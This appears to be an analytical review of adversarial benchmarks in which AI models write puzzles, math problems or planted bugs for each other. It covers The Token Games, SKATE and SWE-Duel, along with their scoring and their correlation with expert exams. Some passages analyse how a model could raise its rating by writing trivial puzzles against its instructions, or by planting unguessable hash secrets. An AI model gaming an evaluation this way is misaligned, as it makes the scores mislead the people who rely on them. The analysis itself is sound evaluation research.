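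P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>j</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

A model rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the actual results most likely, counting each draw as half a win for each side. Traditional Elo uses the same scale but updates the ratings after every game, so they depend on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

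The first version of the tournament, in February 2026, had ten models and 90 duels of ten rounds, and cost less than $200. The October version had 18 entrants, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each entered a second time at low effort, a setting that makes them think for less time. Each pair of entrants met six times, and each entrant proposed first in three of those duels. The 918 duels included 12,852 puzzles and cost $2,348. The tournament has yet to rank the current frontier, because its newest entrants include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

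Rankings from repeat tournaments agreed closely, with a rho of 0.95, but individual duels were less predictable. When the same two models met three times with the same one proposing first, all three duels had the same result in 61% of cases, and in 18% each model won at least once. Results were steadiest for the strongest and weakest models. GPT-4o, by far the weakest, had identical results in 97% of its pairings, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4 mini. As with correlations between tests, including very weak models makes a ranking look more reliable than it is among close rivals.

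### What the rating rewards

The rating depends on who wins each duel, and the winner depends on points from both roles. Henniger and Poesia publish how often each outcome occurred, which is enough to separate each model's points by role. In the table below, a model's net points as proposer are the rounds in which its opponent failed on a valid puzzle, minus those in which its own sample solution was wrong. Its net points as solver are the rounds in which its opponent's sample solution was wrong, minus those in which it failed on a valid puzzle. Each model played 714 rounds in each role.

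| Model | Valid puzzles it solved | Its own puzzles with a wrong solution | Its valid puzzles that opponents failed | Net points as proposer | Net points as solver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 64.3% | +387 | +254 | +641 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 42.3% | +204 | +208 | +412 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 29.8% | +179 | +192 | +371 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 10.5% | 37.7% | +166 | +148 | +314 |
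| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 4.9% | 17.8% | +86 | +176 | +262 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 85.5% | 17.5% | 14.9% | −37 | +129 | +92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | −10 | +12 | +2 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 28.3% | −406 | +166 | −240 |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 74.8% | 0.6% | −533 | −381 | −914 |

The overall ranking depends far more on how well models set problems than on how well they solve them. Across all 18 entrants, net points as proposer have a standard deviation of about 270, compared with about 145 for net points as solver. This helps explain why the overall ranking is almost the same as a ranking by proposer rating, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so these two rankings disagree about only one or two of the 153 pairs.

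The clearest case is GPT-5.5 at low effort, which came fifth at solving valid puzzles but 14th overall because 474 of its 714 sample solutions were wrong. At its ordinary setting, the same model got only 69 wrong. Less thinking lowered its solving rate by about eight percentage points, but it made the model's own puzzles unreliable. Similarly, in the February tournament, GPT-5.2 at its default setting got 88 of its 90 sample solutions wrong and finished last.

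Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite profile, ranking 15th at solving but 11th overall. Its sample solutions were nearly always right, and its puzzles were so easy that opponents failed only 13 of them. When Henniger and Poesia later gave the valid puzzles to three other models outside the duels, those models solved 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's but only 23% of GPT-5.4's.

The scoring rule explains why caution pays. Let v be the probability that a proposer's sample solution works, and f the probability that the solver fails on a valid puzzle. The proposer's expected gain from a puzzle is

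vf − (1 − v).

A trivially easy puzzle has an expected gain of zero. If v is below one half, as it was for five of the 18 entrants, the expected gain is negative however hard the puzzles are. Ten entrants had negative net points as proposers, so they would have done better with trivial puzzles. If GPT-5.5 at low effort had set only trivial puzzles, and its opponents had played as before, it would have come about seventh on total points instead of 15th.

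The overall rating therefore mixes the ability to solve problems with at least three other things: skill at writing problems, risk-taking, and accuracy in judging one's own limits. Some of these involve reasoning. A proposer that checks its arithmetic and detects that the result is unreliable is reasoning well. But a model can also improve its rating by ignoring the instruction to make its puzzles as hard as it can, which has little to do with reasoning.

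Solver points aren't a pure measure of problem-solving either, because they include points from opponents' mistakes. Opponents gave wrong sample solutions in 36% of the rounds in which they set puzzles for GPT-5.4, but in only 14% of those for GPT-4o. A small part of this gap arises because no model plays itself. The rest is probably because proposers respond to the duel's history by attempting more ambitious puzzles when the solver keeps succeeding. The share of valid puzzles that a model solves avoids this problem, so it is the better measure of reasoning alone.

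### Weaker models as examiners

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a tournament that rates models only on their answers. A model sets a question by writing a short program and asking what it will output. In the main experiment, six models played 50 rounds: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four versions of Claude (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 3). Each model set one question per round, and all six models, including the one that set it, answered it.

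An author had three attempts to produce a suitable question. The program had to run without errors, and the author had to supply nine distinct wrong answers for a multiple-choice test. The question also had to differ enough from the author's earlier ones. To check this, Gould and colleagues used a separate model to turn each question into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and rejected questions whose numbers were too similar to those of an earlier question. This rule stops an author from exploiting the same weakness in its rivals for 50 rounds. The Token Games has only an instruction not to repeat puzzles.

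Models' answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order and content of the options. The researchers therefore asked each model each question repeatedly, shuffling the options and using a different set of three wrong answers each time, until they had a stable estimate of the model's probability of answering correctly. They compared every pair of models on every question. The model with the higher probability won, unless the difference was less than 0.05, which counted as a draw.

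These results fed into TrueSkill, a rating system that describes each player's skill with a mean and an uncertainty. Every player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. An unexpected win raises the mean, an unexpected loss lowers it, and results that fit the current estimate mostly reduce the uncertainty. An Elo or Bradley-Terry rating is a single number, so researchers must estimate its uncertainty separately.

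Gould and colleagues also tested whether weaker models can evaluate stronger ones. They first ran a game with only the four weaker models, then had Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer its questions. The questions clearly separated the two stronger models, and the ranking changed little when those models joined the game and set questions of their own.

The model that writes a question doesn't need to know the answer. A computer runs the program and records the output, so a weak model can write a program that it can't follow itself. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote no question that it could answer with a probability above 0.55, yet its questions still helped to rank the other models. In The Token Games, by contrast, a puzzle is valid only if the proposer has found an answer.

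The experiment is also small. It had only two stronger models, from the same company and a generation apart, and chance alone would put two models in the right order half the time. It doesn't show that weak examiners can separate models of similar ability. Some more recent evidence suggests that the choice of question writer matters little. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each wrote 65 questions based on new mathematics papers, and the answering models ranked in the same order on all three sets. But all three question writers were strong models, and they worked from material that people had written.

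A more basic limitation is that any model able to run code can solve SKATE's tasks simply by running the program. The test therefore works only if the organisers take away code execution, which many models now use routinely. It then measures how well a model can trace a program's steps without help, which is only one kind of careful reasoning. Gould and colleagues also warn that all the models may share a blind spot. If none of them writes a certain type of question, the tournament will never test it.

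### Mathematics, bugs and open questions

Xu and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics in a tournament where 19 models each wrote 30 problems. For each problem, the model wrote a prompt asking for a hard problem in a given field, followed that prompt, and then tried to make the result harder. Every other model attempted the problem, and a program checked whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the one given by the model that wrote it. If any answer differed, GPT-5.4 judged whether the problem was well posed and which answer was right. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems. The scoring therefore depends partly on a model's judgment, though Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same decision to keep or exclude a problem in 97.5% of the cases the researchers rechecked.

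Xu and colleagues analyse the answers with the Rasch model, which is the Bradley-Terry model with problems in place of opponents. If s is a solver's ability and d is a problem's difficulty, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s − d)</sup>).

The fit estimates all abilities and difficulties together. An author's rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and the overall rating is the average of the solver and author ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because its problems were the hardest, with other models solving only 62.9% of them on average. This method is more transparent than The Token Games' overall rating because it explicitly gives the two roles equal weight, and a reader who cares only about solving can use the solver rating, which already accounts for the problems' difficulty.

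In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), AI agents hide bugs for each other in real software projects. One agent, the author, adds a new feature to a project, writes tests for it, and plants a bug that a hidden test detects but the visible tests do not. The task is discarded unless a fresh copy of the author can find and fix the bug without being told about it. The opponent receives the same material with a request to review the code, and wins if its version passes all the tests, including the hidden one. The main tournament had 11 entrants, each a model combined with software that lets it act as an agent, and ran for 1,500 turns at a cost of $2,109.

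GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, was the best solver and fixed 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the mini-swe-agent program, was the best author and won 27.3% of its turns in that role, compared with 11.3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 also won more turns in total, but GPT-5.5 ranked first because it lost one match and Claude Opus 4.8 lost two. As in The Token Games, the rating depends only on who won each match, not on the margin.

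A program can check answers only if the problem has a suitable form. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead had three other models judge the questions and answers, so the models writing questions could also ask about subjects such as history and linguistics. In 3,600 rounds between ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. Some rejected questions came with calculations that contradicted the question writer's own answer. However, any mistakes or biases of the judges affect the ranking.

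All four tournaments that score both roles show that solving and writing are related but different:

| Tournament | Entrants | Rank correlation between solving and writing | Best solver | Best writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henniger and Poesia | 18 | 0.75 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 19 | 0.59 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Minn and colleagues | 11 | 0.55 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent |
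| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 0.76 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |

Chen and colleagues report the last correlation, and the other three can be calculated from the published results for each model. The tournaments score writing in different ways, so small differences between the correlations mean little. Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories was 0.68, so scores for solving problems and for writing them correlate about as strongly as scores on tests of different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. An overall rating that combines solving and writing is closer to an average of two benchmarks than to a more precise measurement of one ability.

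The tournaments also test the previous section's prediction that a model should score higher when it has more time to reason. Two models played The Token Games at both ordinary and low effort, and four models did the same in Xu and colleagues' tournament. All six did worse at low effort, both as solvers and as writers. GPT-5.5 produced about 10.8 million tokens (the units in which models process text) across The Token Games at its ordinary setting and about 1.4 million at low effort. The drop in performance is good evidence that the scores depend on the thinking models do during the test and not only on what they already know. It doesn't show which kind of thinking matters, since extra time also helps with long arithmetic and checking for mistakes.

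### Whether a duel can saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Henniger and Poesia argue that their design avoids saturation, because models that get better at solving puzzles should also get better at writing them.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models write harder problems. Minn and colleagues had three successive versions of the model GLM write bug-fixing tasks, then gave them all to the same solver, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The solver failed 1 of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2, and 6 of 14 by GLM-5.3. The samples are small and difficulty did not rise with the middle version, but the newest version wrote harder tasks. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the problems by their two newest entrants defeated at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems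 by everyone else. Most models still had difficulty writing hard problems. About 39% of the valid problems did not separate the solvers, because every solver got them right.

Difficulty also rises within a duel before leveling off. In The Token Games, solvers failed 16% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 25% in the eighth, and the failure rate stayed roughly the same after that.

The results for the best solvers look much more like saturation. GPT-5.4 solved 450 of the 455 valid puzzles it received (98.9%), and GPT-5.5 solved 482 of 494 (97.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. Only their puzzle-writing clearly separates the two models. Even a much better solver than GPT-5.4 could score only slightly higher against the same opponents.

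In the tournament's defence, GPT-5.4 never had to solve its own puzzles, which caused 431 of the 2,090 failures by all solvers. When Henniger and Poesia gave those puzzles back to GPT-5.4 without its earlier notes, it solved only 83% of the valid ones. An opponent that wrote equally hard puzzles would probably lower its solve rate. The ceiling therefore depends on the current entrants, and a strong newcomer could raise it. But the organisers can't commission harder puzzles as exam makers can, so they have to wait for a model that can write them.

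Harder puzzles need not be better tests of reasoning. A proposer can choose a secret word, put it through a cryptographic hash (a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), and ask the solver for the word. If the secret is long and random, reasoning will not find it. If every model learned to do this reliably, each would win the seven rounds in which it proposed and lose the other seven, so every duel would be a draw and all the ratings would be equal. The same would happen if every model could solve every puzzle. The current tournament is far from saturating in either way, since solvers fail on about 23% of valid puzzles.

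Organisers can rule out most impossible puzzles by making models solve their own problems without notes, as Minn and colleagues do. ValyrianTech's *Valyrian Games Leaderboard*, a small independent project in which models write coding challenges for each other, has a similar rule: by default, a model must solve its own challenge in at least three of five attempts before others see it. Minn and colleagues acknowledge that a task can then be no harder than its author can solve. The strongest entrant would face only tasks that some weaker model had solved, and it should solve nearly all of them, as GPT-5.5 did. Without such a rule, difficulty has no limit, but someone has to examine the unsolved puzzles to find out whether better reasoning would have helped.

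## Inspection of the problems that models write

Reviewers usually check expert-written problems before they enter a benchmark. For *AMO-Bench* (2025), a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, at least three experts reviewed each candidate blind, and further reviews confirmed that it was original and at least as hard as problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A tournament has no reviewers, so a program confirms that the proposer's answer works, and the solver's success or failure replaces the difficulty review. Someone still has to read the problems to find out whether they are fair, what makes them hard, whether they are new and how much of reasoning they cover.

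### Wrong answers

In The Token Games, 28.2% of the 12,852 proposals failed on the proposer's own sample solution. The rate ran from 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95.0% for Qwen3-Coder, and five of the 18 entrants produced two-thirds of the failures. Henniger and Poesia list arithmetic slips among the recurring causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, asked for two positive whole numbers u and v such that

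u² − 61v² = 1,

with v above 10<sup>17</sup>. Pierre de Fermat set this equation as a challenge in 1657, and mathematicians have a standard way to generate its solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the theory but multiplied wrongly. It gave u as 6,239,781,660,251,608,001, while the smallest value that works is 6,239,765,965,720,528,801.

Other proposers made errors about how Python behaves. Grok 4.20 wrote a function that returns true only if x equals zero and 1/x is negative. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, "negative zero" would qualify, but Python treats any division by zero as an error, so no input makes the function return true.

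Running the function catches all these mistakes before the solver sees the puzzle. Problems written in words lack this check. In Xu and colleagues' mathematics tournament, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem that amounted to counting the sets of hours on a clock face that contain no two hours less than three apart. Its answer was 199, but the correct number is 98. Most of the other models got it right, and the verifier, GPT-5.4, corrected the answer key. However, a mistake that every model shared would go unnoticed, and the verifier can also choose the wrong answer. When Xu and colleagues reran the verification with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two verifiers picked different answers to two problems, and each was wrong once.

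Some projects also check each problem by comparing different solutions to it. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has models write programming contest problems, each with an efficient solution and a slow, simple one that is unlikely to be wrong. It keeps a problem only if the two programs agree on every test, which raised the share of correct solutions from 86% to 94%. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates logic puzzles for training models and chooses each answer by a vote among several independently written programs. A puzzle then passes only if reviewing models, given just its text, reach the same answer often enough.

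Such checks also discard some good problems. About 4.2% of the problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were sound even though the model that wrote them couldn't solve them.

### Planted solutions

A correct sample solution proves that an answer exists, but not that anyone could reach it by reasoning, because the proposer may have started from the answer and built the puzzle around it.

Suppose a proposer picks two prime numbers, 7,907 and 7,919, multiplies them to get 62,615,533, and asks for a factor of the result other than 1 and the number itself. The proposer has done one multiplication. A solver who tries the primes in order will find the answer on the 999th attempt. A solver with a better idea can round the square root up to 7,913 and notice that

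7,913² − 62,615,533 = 36 = 6²,

so the number must be (7,913 − 6) × (7,913 + 6). This puzzle is hard in a useful way, since insight replaces a thousand steps with two or three.

The shortcut works because the two primes are close together. If the proposer instead picks two unrelated 300-digit primes, it still does only one multiplication, but the shortcut fails. Much of the world's encryption relies on the assumption that nobody can factor such a number in a reasonable time. Recovering a long random secret from its hash is just as hopeless, since 20 random letters allow about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. The best and worst reasoners would both fail at these problems, so their failures provide no information about reasoning, yet the scoring rule still gives the proposer a point.

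Real puzzles from the tournament often fall between these extremes. GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code, and Grok 4.20 failed to solve it. The intended factor was the famous prime 2<sup>127</sup> − 1, which a solver might have found by reasoning that a proposer who needs a very large prime will probably choose a well-known one. GPT-5.5 hid a 24-letter password behind a hash, but the function also required the first eight letters to match the last eight, and the middle eight to be the same letters in capitals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out that the password was "passwordPASSWORDpassword", which appears in a published test of the hash function, so the solution took memory as well as deduction.

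Hash and cipher puzzles are the hardest in the tournament. Henniger and Poesia had GPT-5.4 nano label each puzzle with topic tags. The three models outside the duels solved 36% of the valid puzzles tagged "hmac" (a way of combining a hash with a secret key) and 45% of those tagged "cryptography", compared with 94% for "digit manipulation" and 93% for "perfect squares". The two strongest proposers often wrote puzzles on the hard topics. GPT-5.5 had "cryptography" as its most common tag, at 50.7% of its puzzles, and 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles were tagged "hashing".

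Henniger and Poesia reply that the puzzles are solvable, since either the opponent or the proposer, trying again without its notes, solved 95.0% of the valid ones. The figure was lowest for GPT-5.4, at 85.2%.

The 95.0% is less reassuring than it looks, because most of it consists of puzzles that the opponent had already solved. Planted solutions matter where the opponent failed, since only those puzzles earn the proposer a point. The published counts make it possible to separate them:

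| Proposer | Valid puzzles | Solved by the opponent or by the proposer afresh | Opponent failed | Of those, proposer solved afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 670 | 85.2% | 431 | 332 (77%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 645 | 97.2% | 273 | 254 (93%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 639 | 92.8% | 241 | 195 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 688 | 89.2% | 205 | 131 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 540 | 89.8% | 133 | 78 (59%) |
| All 18 entrants | 9,231 | 95.0% | 2,090 | 1,611 (77%) |

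Nearly a quarter of the puzzles that earned a point have therefore not been shown to be solvable. Some may be solvable but very hard, since the proposer had only one fresh attempt. But a success on a fresh attempt may occasionally be a lucky guess, because a model asked to guess a secret might think of the same one it chose before.

If these doubtful puzzles had earned nothing, GPT-5.4 would have lost 99 of its 387 net points as proposer but would still lead the ranking, about 100 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Lower down, Claude Opus 4.8 would fall behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same measure. Puzzles with a cryptographic theme can still be solved, since GPT-5.5 later solved 93% of its winning puzzles without its notes.

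The results of the three outside solvers support the same conclusion. On GPT-5.4's valid puzzles, Grok 4 Fast solved 2%, GPT-5.4 nano 33% and Qwen3.8 27B 35%. If those puzzles gave a solver nothing to work from, all three models would have scored close to zero. Solving at least a third of them takes some ability that Grok 4 Fast lacks, though that ability could be persistence through long calculations as easily as insight.

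### Difficulty of the right kind

Some puzzles reward insight, such as one by Gemini 3.1 Pro that takes almost no calculation. Its function accepts text that contains only letters and produces itself when Python runs it as code. The text "x" works because the function stores its input in a variable called x, so "x" evaluates to itself. The task looks impossible because programs that reproduce themselves normally need quotation marks and other symbols, and GPT-4o missed the solution.

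Other rounds depended on things that have little to do with reasoning. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a different self-reproducing program, with tight restrictions on which characters it could use. Claude Opus 4.8 derived exactly the intended answer but lost the round because it wrapped the answer in formatting marks.

Exact calculation is probably a larger factor than formatting. A model that hides a solution behind a hash without running code has to compute the hash step by step, and a single error makes the puzzle invalid. Success shows that the model can carry out a long calculation accurately, which is part of reasoning in a broad sense but not what most people mean when they ask how well a model reasons.

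Xu and colleagues let solvers run code on problems by the four strongest authors in their tournament, which helps show how much of the difficulty comes from calculation. The error rate fell only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty came from something else. The same experiment would be informative on the puzzles of The Token Games, where the drop might well be larger because so many of them involve hashes and large numbers.

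Xu and colleagues also found that the difficulty of the problems depends heavily on how the models are asked to write them. Solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the four author models simply wrote a problem in a given field, 9.5% when the models first wrote themselves a prompt, and 25.0% when they then tried to make the problem harder.

The problems suggest that a question is easier when its wording shows which method to use, even if it is highly technical. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology question full of technical terms, which had a solve rate of 17 in 19 because the terms indicate the method. It also asked how many ways there are to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided figure red, blue and green, with four corners of each colour, no two neighbours alike, and each colour following each other colour exactly twice, if rotations and reflections count as the same. A schoolchild can understand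 this question, but its solve rate was only 11 in 19. Weak authors mostly wrote textbook exercises. This contrast rests on Xu and colleagues' own reading of examples they chose, but it fits the large share of problems that every solver got right.

### Originality, as judged by contest setters

In The Token Games, the instruction not to repeat puzzles covers only the current duel, so proposers can reuse a standard idea in duel after duel. Judging originality requires people who know the existing problems well.

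Zhou and colleagues gave models existing problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and had the models add, remove or change conditions to make new ones. They recruited competitive programmers in the top 0.3% to grade the results. The graders found novel or creative design in 23% of the new problems and considered 3.2% good enough for leading international contests. Most of the novelty came from combining known techniques. The problems tended to require specific knowledge or laborious implementation, and seldom depended on a subtle observation.

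This verdict may be too harsh. The eight human setters whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that they often start from an existing problem too. The study doesn't report how many of a human setter's drafts would reach contest standard, and that share might also be low. The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

The experts' quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.71, and GPT-4o's correlated with o3's at 0.72. But o3's ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty, so agreement among models is poor evidence that a problem is good. This weakens the case for projects such as *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance* (2026), which argued that model judges can replace human ones and had Gemini 3.0 Pro score generated mathematics problems on nine qualities, including innovation.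 Gemini 3.0 Pro is newer than o3, and its ratings may be closer to the experts', but that would need to be tested separately.

Difficulty was a better guide, correlating with the experts' quality ratings at up to 0.60. This gives some support to tournaments, which select for difficulty without relying on any model's judgment. The support is weaker where a proposer can make a puzzle hard by planting a secret in it, because a contest setter would reject such a puzzle.

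Computers can produce problems that contest organisers want. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, a system for Euclidean geometry. Its developers submitted ten of its problems to olympiads, and organisers in China and the United States selected three for competitions. But TongGeometry searches systematically through geometric constructions, so its success doesn't carry over to general models that write a puzzle on request.

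### Questions written for students

The most detailed inspection of ordinary generated problems comes from physics teaching. In *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2026), 34 students at ETH Zurich had 90 minutes with a chatbot that wrote practice problems on request, 543 in total. Kortemeyer, who has taught introductory physics for over two decades, read and solved them all and made about 10,000 ratings.

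Only one problem had unrealistic numbers, a freight train that weighed five tonnes, and only five fell outside the course material, including one about cell division. The main weakness was that the problems were dull. Kortemeyer found a disproportionate number of standard problems, generally solvable in one or two steps, and the same scenarios recurred with slight variations. About a third of the students complained that the tasks were too basic or repetitive, and some described them as "always the same type, just new numbers". The more demanding problems were somewhat more likely to come with a wrong answer (a correlation of −0.27).

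The study is weak evidence about how well frontier models can write hard problems, because the students asked for things like "an entry-level problem about torque" rather than the hardest problem possible, and one person gave all the ratings. It is more useful to benchmark makers as a description of what a model tends to write when nobody asks for difficulty. It also gives another reason to be cautious about model judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with Kortemeyer, the best of three inexpensive models scored 0.83 at telling whether an answer was correct, but only 0.23 at rating difficulty.

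Studies of medical exams are more favourable to model-written questions. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, students at the University of Cologne answered 24 pairs of questions. Each pair covered one topic and had one question written by a person and one by GPT-4o. The students got 65% of the human questions right and 67% of the model's, a difference well within chance. But with so few pairs, the study could have missed a real gap of ten percentage points. People also screened the model's questions before the students saw them, and had to ask for new ones on two topics.

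*A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* compares dental exam questions written by Claude Sonnet 5 with questions written by faculty. Without instructions about format, the model based 23 of its questions (76.7%) on clinical cases that require students to apply or analyse what they know. Experienced examiners could not tell the two sets apart and guessed wrong more often than right. The students' results are stronger evidence of quality than the examiners' guesses, because a poor question can still look professional.

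Together, these studies show that models can write sound questions at a level they have mastered, at least if people discard the failures. But a frontier benchmark needs questions at the limit of what any model can do. A question that a third of medical students miss may serve its purpose well and still fail to separate two leading models.

### Coverage

Examiners usually decide what a test should cover before anyone writes a question. In *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan*, for instance, OpenAI's o3 had to write 192 questions across 14 subjects to match the exam's official blueprint. Xu and colleagues similarly divided each model's 30 problems equally among six areas of mathematics. The Token Games has no blueprint, so its coverage depends on which problems the proposers write.

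The models wrote puzzles on a fairly narrow core of topics. Of the puzzles, 49.0% are tagged "modular arithmetic" (calculating with remainders), 44.6% "strings" (operations on text) and 27.4% "bit manipulation" (operations on the ones and zeros of a number). These groups overlap because a puzzle has 5.58 tags on average. The core is narrow partly because the instructions require the answer to be a number or a piece of text, and conditions on remainders and characters are the easiest way to make such an answer hard to find.

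Outside this core, Henniger and Poesia count 2,918 tags that appear on five or fewer puzzles, 81% of all tags, and take this long tail as a sign of variety. Some of the variety is real. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to write puzzles in lambda calculus, a minimal language for describing functions. It also wrote a puzzle that requires a program of at most 50 characters that prints the letter Z a thousand times, in a language with eight commands. But the tagging model started from only 39 examples and made up thousands of labels, so part of the tail may reflect its choice of words, and two puzzles with different rare tags can still require the same kind of thinking.

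The models prefer different topics when they write puzzles, so the content of the test also depends on which models take part. Gemini 3 Flash used bit manipulation in 80.7% of its puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used number theory in 61.1%. GPT-5.5 wrote all of the elliptic-curve cryptography puzzles, so it never had to solve one. Adding a new model can change the mix of topics, so scores from before and after may not be comparable.

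Henniger and Poesia consider the objection that their format measures programming instead of reasoning. They answer that 85% of the puzzles carry at least one tag for mathematics, cryptography or self-reference, and that no software-engineering topic is among the most frequent tags. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address planted solutions, because the cryptography puzzles, where such solutions are most likely, count towards the 85%. It also doesn't show that the puzzles cover reasoning as a whole, since number theory, codes and self-reference test only some kinds of mathematical reasoning.

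### Answers that a program cannot mark

The gaps in coverage come partly from which problems the proposers tend to write, but mostly from the requirement that a program check every answer. A proposer can ask for a number with a certain property, but can't easily ask for a proof that no such number exists. Much of mathematics consists of showing that something can't happen, or always does. For example, no nonzero whole-number square is exactly twice another. There is no input to find, so a proposer could pose this problem only by asking for a formal proof and building a proof checker into the function.

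Benchmarks of human-written problems often leave out proofs too. *EEFSUVA (2025)* draws on lesser-known mathematical olympiads, most of whose problems ask for proofs. It excludes those problems because checking proofs takes time and human judgment, which typically left at most two usable problems per competition. Xu and colleagues accept only a final expression as an answer, and name proof checking as a next step. A model that extrapolates a pattern from small cases can score as well on such tests as one that can prove that the pattern holds.

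The puzzles lack specialist knowledge for a different reason. A proposer could build chemistry into a function, but the code would have to state all the relevant facts as conditions, where the solver could read them, whereas exams such as Humanity's Last Exam test whether a model knows which facts bear on a question. Several of these projects also lack pictures. The Japanese study excluded questions based on images, and many of the physics students said they missed circuit diagrams and sketches.

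Judgment under unclear goals is the hardest ability to reduce to a condition that code can check. The proposer's role comes closest to testing it, because the proposer has to choose a question. But the tournament rewards the proposer for a question that one opponent fails to solve, while a contest setter or a scientist would also want the question to be worth answering.

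## Comparisons with the rankings of expert-authored benchmarks

The puzzles in The Token Games leave out proofs, pictures and specialist knowledge. The tournament could still rank models correctly if the models that do well on its puzzles also do well at other kinds of reasoning. Henniger and Poesia test this by comparing their ranking with those of expert-authored benchmarks, and they conclude that solving puzzles is "highly indicative" of performance on those benchmarks. The strength of the agreement depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are compared.

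### The February tournament and the model left out

For the February tournament, Henniger and Poesia compared the ratings of ten models with public scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. The table gives each model's place in the three rankings, with d² for each exam:

| Model | Tournament | Humanity's Last Exam | d² | GPQA Diamond | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
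| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 7 | 16 | 9 | 36 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 4 | 10 | 36 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 3 | 49 | 5 | 25 |
| Sum | | | 106 | | 82 |

With ten models, rho is 1 − 6 × 106/990 = 0.36 for Humanity's Last Exam and 1 − 6 × 82/990 = 0.50 for GPQA Diamond. The p-values, which are the probabilities that unrelated rankings would produce correlations at least this far from zero, are 0.31 and 0.14.

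The paper's introduction reports higher correlations, 0.58 and 0.63, and calls them significant. They exclude GPT-5.2, which came last in the tournament but third and fifth on the exams. Their p-values are 0.099 and 0.067, so neither is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The results section reports the correlations both with and without GPT-5.2.

Henniger and Poesia ran GPT-5.2 at its default setting and suspect that the public exam scores came from a setting that let it think for longer, although the leaderboards don't specify a setting. This is plausible because, when they gave all 542 valid puzzles to both models after the duels, GPT-5.2 solved 46.9% and GPT-5 mini solved 82.7%, even though GPT-5.2 is well ahead on both exams. GPT-5.5 came only 14th at low effort in the October tournament, which also shows how much the setting can matter.

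However, GPT-5.2 isn't the only model whose scores may not match. Henniger and Poesia could find no score on Humanity's Last Exam for DeepSeek Reasoner or GPT-5.2 Pro, so they used the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 Pro, which they considered the closest substitutes. DeepSeek Reasoner accounts for the second-largest mismatch in the table. Each of the following exclusions has a reasonable justification:

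| Models left out | Models remaining | Rho with Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.36 |
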